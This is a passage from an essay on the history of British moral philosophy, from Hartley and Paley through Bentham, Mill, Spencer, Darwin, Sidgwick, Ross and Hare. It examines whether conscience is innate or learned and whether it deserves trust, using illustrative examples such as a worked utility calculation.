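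Hartley could also explain why a family resents an arsonist but not lightning. Small children, he thought, get angry at whatever hurts them. They gradually learn that threats work only on living creatures that understand them, and that a stick can't feel revenge, so their anger passes from the stick to the person holding it. Once they have ideas of right and wrong, they learn to limit their anger to undeserved injuries. As evidence, he pointed to adults who still get angry at stones, accidents, and even punishments they admit are just. We would expect such anger if resentment began as a general reaction to pain, but also if resentment were inborn and experience only directed it.

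Association can produce vices as easily as virtues. A man who often gives way to anger may come to enjoy other people's suffering for its own sake, and Hartley thought that some people reach a "pure disinterested cruelty". So he needed a reason to trust conscience over any other strong feeling that association has built up. He argued that conscience is the sum of all our other pleasures and pains, so far as they are consistent with one another, and that it therefore opposes any single desire with the force of a person's whole nature.

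This explains why conscience often feels powerful, but not why anyone should obey it. The miser's love of money also combines many pleasures, and it may overpower all his other motives. Hartley could reply that avarice, unlike virtue, conflicts with the rest of a person's nature. But a persecutor whose parents, friends and priests all praise the burning of heretics may feel no conflict.

Hartley challenged anyone who believed in a moral instinct to produce a moral judgement that did not depend on earlier associations. Nobody could easily do this, because a child old enough to express a moral judgement has already had years of pleasures, pains and scoldings. Hartley admitted that some associations form so early, and are so closely connected with ordinary human life, that they look like instincts.

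### Paley's wild boy

In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), William Paley, a clergyman who had taught at Cambridge, proposed a test that would remove the associations. He based it on a Roman story. During a political purge, Caius Toranius told the soldiers where his father was hiding and how to recognise him. When they caught the old man, he asked whether his son was safe and had pleased his commanders. An officer told him that his son had betrayed him, then stabbed him.

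Paley asked whether a boy who had grown up wild, like the one caught some years earlier in the woods near Hanover, would feel any of the disapproval that we feel on hearing the story. Such a boy would have had no parents, teachers or companions to influence him. Paley thought that people who believe in a moral sense must say that he would, and that their opponents must say that he would not. He added that nobody was ever likely to try the experiment.

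The case for a moral sense, as Paley put it, is that we immediately approve of generosity and condemn treachery, even when we have nothing to gain and often without being able to give a reason. People in all ages and countries supposedly do the same.

The opponents of the moral sense deny that people agree so widely about right and wrong. They cite the familiar examples of Spartan theft and the killing of aged parents, and add that suicide has been heroic in one age and a crime in another. They say that some peoples practise free love without shame, and that some American tribes, according to travellers, enjoyed watching a prisoner writhe at the stake. Even in Paley's England, people praised or condemned duelling according to their age, sex and rank, and some thought it dishonourable to forgive an insult while others thought it noble.

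The prisoner at the stake is the most damaging example on the list for Hutcheson, because he had said that a country where bystanders felt no dislike of torture would count against him. He could answer that the spectators had lost friends to the prisoner's tribe and so were not impartial. The other examples do him less harm, because he had already explained Spartan theft and the killing of the old by what people believed about the consequences.

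Paley's sceptics admit that people everywhere esteem some kinds of conduct more than others. To explain this, they suggest that someone once approved of a kind of act because it was useful to him, or because he saw that it would be. The approval then returned whenever he thought of such acts, even when he no longer stood to gain. They compare him to a rich old miser, with no family or friends to spend money on, who is as delighted by a profit as he was on the day he opened his shop.

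Paley thought that once some people approve of an act, others copy their approval. If children have any instinct at all, he thought, it is for imitation. A boy hears his mother say "how wicked!" in a certain tone and repeats it, and he soon comes to feel what the words express. Books, conversation, praise and punishment strengthen the feeling as he grows up. Hartley had stressed the benefits and harms that each person experiences, but in Paley's account most people never need to notice an act's benefit, because they learn their approval from others. A custom could therefore survive long after it had stopped being useful, or spread without ever having been useful to anyone but a chieftain.

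Paley also argues that no moral rule holds without exception, so none can be innate. For example, we may lie to a thief or a madman, and nobody has to keep a promise to commit a crime. The argument doesn't count against Hutcheson, whose moral sense contained no rules. It is also a poor argument in general, since hunger is innate and yet goes away when we are ill. Paley mentions another argument, that nature could not make us approve of an act without also giving us the idea of it. He saw that this would equally disprove animal instincts, and expected it to convince nobody.

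Critics argued that the wild boy could not settle whether people have a moral sense by nature. The Cambridge geologist Adam Sedgwick replied in the 1830s that the boy would not understand the story, and would have no word for his horror if he felt any. The American theologian Archibald Alexander also rejected such a case as evidence either way in his chapter *Conscience, or the Moral Faculty*.

They were right, at least if the boy felt nothing. He would not know what a father is or what it means to trust one. A child who grows up alone doesn't speak either, but that hardly shows that humans have no natural capacity for language, since some innate capacities need company to develop. But if the boy understood the story and condemned Toranius, that would be good evidence for a moral sense.

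Paley concluded that moral instincts either don't exist or can't be told apart from prejudices and habits, so it isn't safe to argue from them. Aristotle had thought it self-evident that nature meant barbarians to be slaves, and Paley suspected that the merchants trading on the African coast still did. He thought that people who base morality on instincts will usually end up excusing existing practices.

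He also asked what authority such an instinct would have. A man who goes against his conscience will feel remorse, but he may decide that the profit is worth it, and then the instinct gives him no further reason to behave. If he is told that the remorse is a sign of God's will, his reason to behave becomes God's will, and Paley preferred to start there. He argued that God wants his creatures to be happy, so we can learn what he wants by asking what promotes happiness, and that God will reward us for doing it. Someone who secretly holds a dead friend's money therefore has a motive to follow God's rules even if no other person will find out. The argument gives no such motive to anyone who doubts that God exists or that he rewards honesty.

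### Bentham on likes and dislikes

Jeremy Bentham, an English legal reformer, did not appeal to an afterlife in his moral theory. In a long footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed in 1780, published in 1789), he mocked the phrases that moralists use to avoid admitting that they are relying on their own opinions. One man says that he has "a thing made on purpose to tell him what is right", and calls it a moral sense. Another changes "moral" to "common" and claims that everyone has this sense, discounting anyone who disagrees with him. Others appeal to the understanding, the fitness of things or the law of nature. Bentham thought they all meant that they liked some acts and disliked others.

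Bentham put a dilemma to anyone who relied on moral feelings. If you make your own feeling the rule for everybody, you are a despot. If you let everyone follow their own feeling, there are as many standards of right and wrong as there are people, and nobody can settle a disagreement.

The charge damages Price most, because he could not say how to tell who is mistaken when two people claim to see opposite truths. It damages Hume less, because other people can check whether a speaker has taken the general point of view. Hutcheson's moral sense approves of wanting everyone to be happy, so it leads to nearly the same rule as Bentham's.

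Bentham's principle needs a starting point too. He began by saying that pain and pleasure are our "two sovereign masters", which determine what we do and show us what we ought to do. But if pleasure governs me, it is presumably my own pleasure, and this gives me no reason to care equally about a stranger's. Bentham conceded that nobody can prove the principle of utility, because we can't prove the thing we use to prove everything else. An opponent may then say that Bentham approves of general happiness because he likes it.

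Bentham also held that words such as "ought" and "right" have a meaning only when we interpret them by the principle of utility. If that were so, asking whether it would be right to hang an innocent man to please a large crowd would mean asking only whether the hanging would produce more happiness than misery. But someone could already know that it would and still want to know whether it was right.

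Bentham could fairly reply that his starting point is more useful than his opponents'. Two people who accept it can settle a dispute about a law by finding out what the law does, while two people with opposite moral senses have no such way to settle it. But this advantage doesn't show that he chose the right thing to measure. A principle of growing as much wheat as possible would settle disputes even more neatly. We think happiness is a better aim than wheat because we care about happiness, and Bentham's theory depends on that concern as much as Hutcheson's did.

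### The calculus

Bentham said that the value of a pleasure or pain depends on seven things: how strong it is (intensity), how long it lasts (duration), how likely it is (certainty), how soon it will come (propinquity), how likely it is to lead to more of the same (fecundity), how unlikely it is to lead to its opposite (purity), and how many people it affects (extent). He later wrote a rhyme to help readers remember the list.

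Suppose a village can afford either a feast next week or a clean well next summer. The figures are invented.

| | Feast | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 5 units of pleasure an hour | 3 units of pain an hour prevented |
| Duration | 4 hours | 100 hours |
| Certainty | 1 | 0.8 |
| Extent | 200 guests | 20 people who would otherwise fall ill |
| First effects, multiplied out | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Fecundity | 0 | +400, from what the 20 can do while healthy |
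| Impurity | −1,200, from 50 hangovers of 6 hours at 4 units an hour | 0 |
| Total | 2,800 | 5,200 |

The village should dig the well. But the table leaves out propinquity. If pleasures a year away count for only half as much, the well's total falls to 2,600, which is less than the feast's. Andrew Bassford, in *Conscientious Utilitarianism; or, the Utilitarians Who Walk Away from Omelas*, doubts that propinquity matters from a purely quantitative point of view, and compares it to the way economists value money now above money later. He seems right, because a villager who is ill next summer will suffer as much as if he were ill next week, and certainty already covers the chance that something will go wrong in the meantime.

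The villagers can count guests and hours, but nobody has a unit for these pleasures, so someone has to decide that a feast is worth 5 an hour and a hangover 4. A villager who loves feasts may choose different numbers from one whose child is ill. Bentham did not expect people to follow the whole procedure before every decision, only to keep it in view. Even with rough figures, the procedure is useful because it makes the villager who wants a feast say how many people he thinks will enjoy it and what will happen to them afterwards.

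### Whewell against Mill

Paley's *Principles* became a textbook at Cambridge, and William Whewell, the Master of Trinity College, wanted to undo its influence. In his *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy in England* (1852), he divided moralists into those who judge acts by some external object, such as pleasure, and those who rely on an inner principle, such as conscience or reason, and he belonged to the second group. John Stuart Mill, whose father had been Bentham's ally, replied the same year in a hostile review and returned to the subject in *Utilitarianism*.

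Whewell objected that Bentham's principle can't guide us because nobody can calculate all the pleasure and pain that will follow from an act. Mill answered that, by the same reasoning, prudence would be impossible. No one can foresee everything that will follow from getting drunk on a particular occasion, but people know well enough what drunkenness does. They know the effects of lying and theft in the same way, because mankind has long experience of each of these kinds of act.

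Mill called the rules that sum up this experience secondary principles. He compared them to the sailors' almanac and also to signposts, which a traveller may use without forgetting where he is going. He thought people should apply these rules directly in ordinary life and appeal to happiness itself only when two of them conflict, as when someone can keep bad news from a dangerously ill man only by lying to him. Mill saw a clear advantage for his theory in such conflicts, because writers who believe in several independent moral principles need some way of ranking them. He complained that these writers seldom even list their principles.

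Whewell also objected that if pleasure is the standard, we must count the pleasures of animals, and might have to sacrifice human happiness to that of pigs or dogs. He expected his readers to find this intolerable. Mill accepted the consequence. He said that as people become less selfish, they will increasingly call a practice immoral if it causes animals more pain than it gives human beings pleasure, and that if they don't, the principle of utility deserves to be condemned. He pointed out that slaveholders had once found it just as absurd to count the interests of their slaves.

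It is a fine reply, but an odd one for Mill. He defended his principle by predicting what people would feel once they were less selfish, and he was prepared to give it up if he turned out to be wrong. He was therefore treating an enlightened moral response as evidence about the principle, which is close to what Whewell's side believed.

Mill's main complaint was that Whewell treated prevailing opinions as their own justification. If a conviction needs no outside support, nobody can show that it is wrong, and morality stops improving. This is a little unfair to Whewell, who thought that people come to see moral truths gradually, as they had come to see the truths of mechanics, so that a principle may be self-evident only to a trained mind. But a slaveholder will say that his own mind is the trained one, and Whewell then needs an answer that doesn't appeal to what either of them finds evident.

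The rule against lying illustrates Mill's point that the two schools share most of their rules but not their evidence for them. Whewell treats the rule as something like an axiom, while Mill treats it as something learned from experience, like the discovery that a certain bark cures fevers. If lying turned out to do no harm at all, Mill would have to abandon the rule, but Whewell could keep it. Since lying does do harm, both men can follow the rule all their lives without finding out which of them is right about it. However, if a utilitarian's estimates of consequences always favour the rules he grew up with, those rules may be influencing his estimates.

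### Acquired but natural

In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill asks why anyone should feel bound by the principle of utility. As Bassford observes, this is a question about both motives and the source of obligation. Mill's answer is conscience, by which he means the pain that a properly brought-up person feels on violating a duty. Like Hartley, he thinks conscience is a compound. The pain becomes mixed with sympathy, love, fear, religious feeling, memories of childhood and the wish for other people's esteem, and he thinks this mixture explains why people find conscience mysterious.

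Mill believed that moral feelings are acquired but still natural. Human beings naturally talk, build cities and farm, though they have to learn how. He thought the moral faculty grows out of human nature in a similar way, developing a little by itself and much more with cultivation.

Mill saw a difficulty in the view that moral feeling is acquired. Education can attach conscience to almost anything, and he thought that merely artificial associations tend to dissolve when people examine them. He had experienced this himself. His father had brought him up on the theory of association, using praise and blame to attach his pleasures to the general good. According to his *Autobiography* (1873), he asked himself at twenty whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realised that he would not. He blamed his habit of analysis for wearing away feelings that his teachers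 had attached only artificially. He began to recover when a Frenchman's recollection of his own father's death moved him to tears.

So Mill looked for something in human nature that would support utilitarian feelings when people examined them, and found it in the desire for unity with other people. Anyone who lives among equals has to consider their interests and work with them, and gradually comes to think of himself as someone who pays regard to others as a matter of course. Mill expected this feeling to grow stronger as societies became more equal. His account explains concern for those we have to cooperate with better than concern for strangers who can do nothing for us, or for animals, whose treatment he had made a test of his principle.

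### Justice

Mill devoted the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* to justice, because the feeling that some acts are unjust seems much stronger than a judgement that they do harm, and very different from it. Butler and Smith had relied on that feeling. Mill traced it to sympathy and the impulse to defend ourselves, rather than to any idea of usefulness. Animals try to hurt whatever has hurt them or their young. Human beings can sympathise with a whole country or all mankind, and are intelligent enough to see that a threat to others may also threaten them, so they want to punish people who have injured someone else.

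Mill held that the desire for revenge is not moral in itself. It becomes moral when we direct it only against conduct that harms society, and hold it back when our own injury concerns no one else. He said that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect us in possessing, and that the only reason he could give for this protection was general utility. The feeling is so strong because the interest at stake is security. We can do without most good things, but we can't enjoy any of them if anyone stronger than us may take them away.

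Mill also argued that the feeling of justice can't be the standard, because it supports both sides of many disputes. Some people feel that a talented worker deserves higher pay, while others feel that he has done no more than his best and that his talent has already brought him enough advantages. Mill thought only social utility could decide between them. He allowed exceptions to the rules of justice as well. To save a life, it may be a duty to steal medicine, or to kidnap the only doctor who can help and force him to treat the patient.

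Mill's account of why injustice makes us angry is better than Hume's, because it includes the resentment Smith described and still explains why we value the rules. It does less well with the case of a judge who secretly hangs an innocent man, since nobody feels less secure if nobody finds out. If the hanging would do more good than harm, Mill has explained why we are certain it is wrong but has not shown that we are right.

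### Does a learned conscience deserve trust?

Showing that people acquire a moral feeling defeats one defence of it. Hutcheson and Butler thought that God had made us to approve and condemn as we do, but that argument can't support a boy's horror of incest if he got it from his nurse. People also have to learn arithmetic, though, and nobody trusts it less for that reason. How far we should trust something we learned depends on whether that way of learning tends to lead people to the truth.

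Association is a fairly reliable guide to some things. A girl who has come to admire promise-keeping because people who kept their promises treated her well has learned something true about promises. But a planter's son learns by the same process to admire obedient slaves, because their obedience makes his family comfortable. His admiration comes from his own benefit, and the slaves' suffering doesn't affect it unless something makes him notice it. Imitation is a weaker guide still, since a child who copies his neighbours picks up their mistakes along with whatever their ancestors learned from experience.

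If the miser asked what he wanted money for, he could discover that he still loves it although it no longer does him any good. We can test a moral feeling in the same way. If it once protected people but now protects nobody, we have a reason to reconsider it. That doesn't prove the feeling is mistaken, because the test assumes that a moral feeling must serve a purpose. Whewell would have said that treachery is wrong even when it harms nobody.

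Mill pointed out that even an innate sense of justice would need checking, since it might mislead us as our other instincts sometimes do. A utilitarian can't dismiss an opponent's horror of treachery merely because the opponent was taught it, since on Hartley's account, and largely on Mill's, the utilitarian acquired his own concern for the happiness of strangers in much the same way.

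## From Spencer and Darwin to Hare, 1860s–1981: instinct and calculation combined

Hartley and Mill thought each child builds a conscience from his own pleasures, pains and lessons. Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher who tried to explain minds and societies through evolution, thought the experience of the child's ancestors also contributed to his conscience.

Spencer was surprised to find that Mill's *Utilitarianism* classed him among the doctrine's opponents. He protested in a letter to Mill in February 1863, part of which is reprinted in Liberty Matters' *Spencer on Utilitarianism* (2014). He agreed that happiness is the ultimate end, but he objected to a morality made up only of rules drawn from experience. He wanted a science that would deduce from "the laws of life and the conditions of existence" which kinds of act necessarily produce happiness. People would then obey the deduced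 rules without estimating the happiness at stake each time. Mill replied in a footnote to his last chapter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Herbert Spencer*, that he disagreed only with the word "necessarily".

### Spencer's inherited experience

In the same letter, Spencer argued that experiences of what is useful and harmful, repeated over many generations, had gradually changed human beings until they were born with moral intuitions. On this theory, a girl may be horrified by treachery even if no traitor has ever hurt her, because traitors hurt her ancestors. Spencer could therefore agree with Hutcheson that moral feelings are innate in the child, and with Hartley that they develop from experience, though for Spencer the experience was that of earlier generations.

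Richard Hutton, a critic, took Spencer to mean that people had once seen that truthfulness was useful, made a habit of approving of it, and then forgotten the reason. In *Morals And Moral Sentiments* (1871), Spencer replied that people need never have seen the reason, because association can form a feeling without anyone noticing. A child who always gets jam after medicine may loathe that jam for life, even though he knows it did him no harm. Most people enjoy the cawing of rooks, an ugly noise, because they heard it on holidays.

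Spencer thought that moral feelings form in the same way. A baby cries at an angry face before it can know what anger leads to. Spencer supposed this was because scowls had accompanied pain throughout human history and long before it. The growing child adds its own experience of slaps and stolen toys. A boy in a warlike tribe hears adults praise the brave and jeer at cowards, and he feels as they do long before he could work out that courage protects the tribe. Spencer concluded that the moral feeling comes first and later lets people recognise the usefulness of what they praise.

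Hartley could have accepted the slaps and the praise, since they act on the child's own mind. But to explain the baby's inborn fear, Spencer had to assume that the associations its ancestors formed during their lives changed their bodies in ways their children inherited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* calls this Lamarckian use-inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. It would mean that a man who learned to hate jam could have children who were born hating it. Biologists later gave it up as an explanation of instincts.

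Natural selection can explain the baby's fear without use-inheritance. Babies who shrank from angry adults may have survived more often, whatever their parents had learned. In Spencer's theory, an inherited feeling sums up a great many pleasures and pains, so a utilitarian has some reason to trust it. But natural selection preserves whatever helped people leave descendants, whether or not it made anyone happy, and violent jealousy may have done that as well as kindness did.

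Even if use-inheritance were real, the record would be biased. A planter's pleasures and pains would lead his descendants to approve of obedient slaves. Spencer knew that old feelings could be bad guides. He thought dread of chiefs, ghosts and gods had led people to commit atrocities with a good conscience, and that sympathy had grown strong only as societies became peaceful. He expected sympathetic feelings to challenge the older ones, and he welcomed this. But then the feelings he trusted most had the shortest history, so he must have trusted them for some reason other than the length of the record.

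### Darwin's four stages

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. Piers J. Hale, a historian of science, describes this argument as an answer to Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for human morality. Darwin divided the development of conscience into four stages.

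The social instincts come first. They make animals enjoy each other's company, feel some sympathy and help one another, but only within their own group. Darwin repeated a naturalist's report of a large male baboon that went back down a hillside, among a pack of dogs, to fetch a young one left behind. He thought communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring.

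Memory and reflection turn the instincts into a conscience. Every autumn some swallows desert their late broods because the urge to migrate has grown stronger than the urge to feed them. If a swallow could remember and reflect, Darwin wrote, she would arrive in the south in an agony of remorse. The urge to migrate would have gone, but she would keep picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger. People do remember and reflect. Hunger is hard to recall after a meal, while the wish for other people's approval hardly ever leaves us. A thief may therefore wonder afterwards why he stole. This explains how people can regret giving in to a desire that was stronger at the time.

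A community can use language to tell its members how it wants them to behave, and they listen because sympathy makes them care about praise and blame. Habit then strengthens both their sympathy and their obedience, until a hungry man no longer thinks of stealing.

Darwin partly noticed a weakness in the second stage, which is that some unsocial desires also last a long time. In a footnote he called hatred one of the most persistent feelings, and he thought an early human's conscience would have reproached him for *failing* to take revenge. So if conscience comes from whichever desire lasts longest, a person may feel obliged to murder. Darwin cited a magistrate in Western Australia who reported that an Aboriginal man whose wife had died of disease felt bound to kill a woman of a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life, and for months the man grew thin and could not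 rest. He then disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, having killed a woman, according to his other wife. Darwin accepted that the man's remorse was real. He thought a community's opinion usually reflects some rough experience of what is good for it, but is often badly wrong.

Darwin disagreed with Mill about whether moral feelings are innate. Social feelings are plainly innate in other animals, and he saw no reason why they should not be innate in humans. He was less sure about Spencer's idea that the effects of experience are inherited. He did not think it improbable that people inherit virtuous tendencies, and he had heard of rich families in which a tendency to steal seemed to be passed down. But if the habits of many generations became innate, senseless customs should become innate too, and Hindu children should be born with a horror of forbidden food. He had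 found no evidence of this. His explanation of the social instincts did not depend on inherited habit, because natural selection could produce them without it.

Hutcheson had asked what "secret Chain" connects each person with mankind, and could only answer that we have a moral sense. McGregor, in *Making Sense of Moral Perception*, thinks Darwin supplied the missing explanation. If Darwin is right, instinct connects us only with our own group, not with all mankind as Hutcheson hoped. Darwin thought reason could extend our sympathy further. As tribes merge into nations, each person can see by "the simplest reason" that he ought to extend his sympathy to fellow citizens he has never met. After that, only an artificial barrier keeps him from extending it to all nations, and eventually to animals. Darwin did not answer Hume's argument that reason alone can't make anyone care.

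Darwin also proposed judging conduct by the general good of the community instead of by happiness, because the social instincts had developed for that good. He thus treated the origin of a feeling as if it settled what makes acts right. He defined the general good as rearing as many vigorous and healthy individuals as possible. By that definition, a government that forced women to bear as many healthy children as they could would be promoting the general good. Darwin admitted that the definition would perhaps need some limits.

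### What the bees would agree about

Darwin warned that another species might have a conscience very different from ours. If people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

Suppose bees could talk, and after careful thought they all agreed that they had a duty to kill their brothers. Their shared instinct would completely explain the agreement, and a visitor would learn from it only what bees are like. Shared instinct could also explain why humans agree that parents should look after their children. Butler appealed to what people in all ages and countries profess, but those people were all human, so a shared instinct could explain their agreement too.

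But the example doesn't show that bees and humans would have conflicting standards. Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer, complained that it turned the principles of social duty upside down. Darwin replied that the bees' instincts exist for the good of their community. Drones do no work, and in autumn, when food runs short, the workers drive them out to die. A utilitarian bee might defend that, in which case the two species would be following the same principle in different circumstances, as Hume thought the Athenians and the French were. One could test whether the bees reason this way by giving the hive more honey than it could ever eat. Thoughtful bees would then see no need for the killing if they had been judging by consequences, but would still think it sacred if they had not.

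Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, remarked in a review that a superior bee would want a milder way of keeping the population down. Darwin doubted it, because many of the peoples he called savages controlled their numbers by killing baby girls. His reply is about what bees would do, and it relies on travellers' reports of the kind Hutcheson had distrusted. But Sidgwick's remark also raises the possibility that a bee who could reason might find fault with her own instinct. To do so, she would need some principle that she hadn't simply inherited along with it.

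### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), looked for such principles. He was a utilitarian, but he thought that utilitarianism had to rest on an intuition, since no amount of observation could show that we ought to promote everybody's happiness. He also knew how easily people mistake other things for intuitions. A well-brought-up person sees at a glance what is polite, just as he seems to see what is right, although only custom makes it polite. So Sidgwick set four conditions that a principle should meet before anyone treats it as self-evident:

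1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, which should separate it from strong feelings and from opinions that are merely familiar.
3. It is consistent with the other principles we accept as self-evident.
4. Other competent judges do not deny it.

The fourth condition gives agreement a smaller role than Butler did. If someone denies what I affirm, and I have no more reason to think he is mistaken than that I am, I can't remain certain. Sidgwick compared this to the sciences, where even experts rely on the belief that other experts have examined the evidence and do not seriously disagree. Disagreement among experts can therefore destroy certainty. But agreement can't make a principle self-evident, since someone who accepts it only because everyone else does has not seen for himself that it is true. The bees would easily meet the fourth condition,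 so much depends on the second.

Almost everyone accepts that we ought to keep our promises. But Sidgwick thought that thoughtful people don't all agree that a promise is binding if it was obtained by threats or lies, if circumstances have changed completely, or if keeping it would now hurt the person it was made to or ruin the promiser for the sake of a small benefit.

Normally the person who received a promise can release you from it, but a man holding money for a dead friend can't be released this way. Some people think this makes the promise more sacred, while others would ask what the friend would want now, if he knew that his daughter had become rich and the holder's children were hungry. If we leave the rule about keeping promises vague, it fails the first test. If we make it precise, people disagree about it, and it needs so many qualifications that it no longer looks self-evident.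 Sidgwick found that the other maxims of common-sense morality generally fail in the same way.

### The axioms that survive

Sidgwick thought that a few abstract principles pass. *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism* names three: justice, prudence and rational benevolence. Justice says that if an act is right for me, it is right for anyone relevantly like me in similar circumstances, and merely being me is not a relevant difference. Prudence requires me to care about my future good as much as my present good, except that I may allow for the future being less certain. Benevolence holds that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view, so I should treat other people's good as I treat my own, unless theirs is smaller or I am less sure I can bring it about.

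The principle of justice passes Sidgwick's tests partly because it requires so little. A thief can accept it if he is willing to let others steal from him. The principle of benevolence requires much more. Sidgwick combined it with a separate argument that happiness is the only thing good in itself, and so arrived at utilitarianism.

But he also found it reasonable for each person to aim at his own greatest happiness. He could not prove that duty and self-interest always coincide without assuming a God, or some moral order in the universe, that rewards duty. Two principles that looked equally evident to him might therefore conflict, and by his third test at least one of them would then need changing. He ended the book without solving this problem.

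Sidgwick had a further argument for readers who trusted common-sense morality more than axioms. He called that morality unconsciously utilitarian. He thought morality had always been developing towards utilitarianism, its adult form. Like Spencer, he did not think that people had first calculated consequences and then forgotten doing so. He wrote in a preface that reflection on common-sense morality keeps revealing an implicit reference to some further end. For example, people excuse a man who breaks a promise made with a knife at his throat, and it would be bad for everyone if robbers could rely on such promises. When two rules conflict, people ask which choice would do more harm.

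This fits many exceptions to the familiar rules, though an ingenious utilitarian could probably find a use for almost any exception after the fact. It doesn't fit the cases that Butler and Smith relied on. Sidgwick accepted that the match was imperfect and thought that utilitarians should correct the rules that didn't fit. He also accepted that an act might be right if done in secret but wrong if people knew of it. By that reasoning, the man with the hungry children might be right to keep the deposit. Sidgwick saw that this view would shock people and added that the view itself should stay more or less secret.

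Philosophers still disagree about which argument Sidgwick relied on. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, reports that John Rawls took him to justify utilitarianism by showing that it fits common-sense morality better than its rivals do, while Peter Singer took him to rest it on self-evident axioms. If Rawls is right, common-sense morality can count against utilitarianism where the two conflict, but if Singer is right, the axioms can overrule common-sense morality.

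### Ross: 1,000 units against 1,001

Hurka (2014), in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, places Sidgwick in the same school as W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher two generations younger. Both believed that we know some moral truths directly. Ross thought one of them was that we have a duty to keep promises. The utilitarians he mainly had in mind, G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, counted things besides pleasure as good but still held that the right act is the one that produces the most good.

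Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, imagines that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for another man, to whom you have promised nothing. Everything else is equal. If the right act is the one that does the most good, you must break the promise for the sake of one unit. Ross thought that hardly anyone would accept this on reflection, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise.

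A utilitarian will say that everything else is never equal, because a kept promise strengthens people's trust in each other and a broken one weakens it. Ross let him put this into the sum. Say that keeping the promise adds *x* units of trust and breaking it costs *y*. The totals are then

1,000 + *x* for keeping it, and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it.

If *x* and *y* are both 50, keeping the promise produces 1,050 units of good and breaking it produces 951. But if the other act does 1,101 units of good before we subtract the loss of trust, breaking the promise produces 1,101 − 50 = 1,051, and the utilitarian must again break it for a single extra unit. Ross also suspected that one broken promise does very little to general trust. He imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not weaken anyone's trust, but Ross thought that anyone who concluded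 that the duty no longer existed had not considered what a promise is.

Ross explained the duty to keep a promise by saying that a promise puts you in a new relation to a particular person. He objected that utilitarians treat other people only as possible recipients of benefits, when they may also be your creditors, your children or people who once helped you. He listed seven kinds of duty: keeping faith, making up for wrongs you have done, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving yourself, and not injuring others, which he thought more stringent than doing good. He called each a prima facie duty, meaning a feature of an act that would make it your duty if no other morally important feature counted against it. For example, you may have to break a promise to meet someone in order to help the victims of an accident, but the promise is still a reason to go.

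This is a fairly good reply to Sidgwick. He had tested "keep your promises" as a rule for deciding what to do, and found that it had too many exceptions to hold. "A promise always counts in favour of keeping it" remains true in most of those cases, because a reason that is outweighed is still a reason. Two such reasons can also favour opposite actions without contradicting each other. Promises made at knifepoint remain a problem, since many people would say that they don't count at all.

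In Ross's view, we come to know these principles much as we come to know that two and two make four. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four matches, then notices the same thing with balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that two and two must always make four. We see that we have a duty to keep one promise, then another, and with maturity we see that any promise creates such a duty. Only the general principles are certain. When duties conflict, we have to weigh them as we judge a poem with some good lines and some bad ones, and we reach at best a probable opinion. So Ross can't say whether 1,100 or 2,000 units would be enough to justify breaking the promise. Mill had complained of moralists who provide no way to rank their principles, and Ross's only answer is that it matters more for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple.

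Ross held that the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, as perceptions are the data of science. He thought we should reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. He reported that he had tried hard to give up his belief about promises and could not. But Aristotle was also thoughtful and well educated, and he was sure that slavery could be just. To reject this view, Ross would have to show that it conflicts with something Aristotle was surer of, such as the duty not to injure others.

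The hive is harder for Ross to explain because he claimed that the basic duties hold in any possible universe that contains moral agents, including reasoning bees. A bee might agree that she has a duty not to injure her brothers but think that her duty to the hive outweighs it. If she saw no reason at all to spare them, however long she reflected, Ross would have to call her blind to a moral truth, and she could say the same of him.

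### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare, another Oxford philosopher, tried to find room for Ross's duties inside utilitarianism. He developed Mill's idea of secondary rules into a theory of two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles that we learned in our upbringing, and we feel guilty when we break them. At the critical level, we calculate consequences. Hare described an archangel who knows everything, thinks instantly and never favours himself, and so doesn't need intuitive principles. At the other extreme is the "prole", who can't think critically at all and must get his principles from others. Hare thought that each of us is a bit of both, at different times and to different degrees.

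In Hare's account, people use critical thinking to decide what to do when intuitive principles conflict, and to choose which principles people should learn in the first place. In his example of a conflict, a man has promised his children a picnic, and then an old friend from Australia turns up and wants to see Oxford that same afternoon. For both uses, Hare said, you must imagine yourself in the place of everyone affected and give their preferences the same weight as your own. He took moral judgements to be prescriptions addressed to everyone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him among those who try to justify moral judgements without treating them as true or false descriptions.

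Calculating consequences can give people a reason not to calculate case by case, as some invented figures show. Suppose the people of a town are tempted to break 100 promises a year, and breaking 10 of them would do 20 units of good each. If the townspeople have learned to keep their word regardless, they miss those 200 units. If they have learned to break a promise whenever they think it will do more good, they break 50, including those 10, because temptation distorts their judgement. They gain the 200 units but lose 15 on each of the 40 mistakes, or 600 altogether, which leaves them 400 worse off than if they had kept every promise. A utilitarian should therefore bring up children to feel about promises much as Ross did.

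Hare could then explain our reluctance to break a promise for one extra unit of good as the result of a sound upbringing, which has prepared us for a world where nobody can measure good to one part in a thousand. An archangel who knew the figures would break the promise. This shows that we would have Ross's intuition even if utilitarianism were true, but not that the intuition is wrong. Ross had also asked his readers to imagine that they knew the figures.

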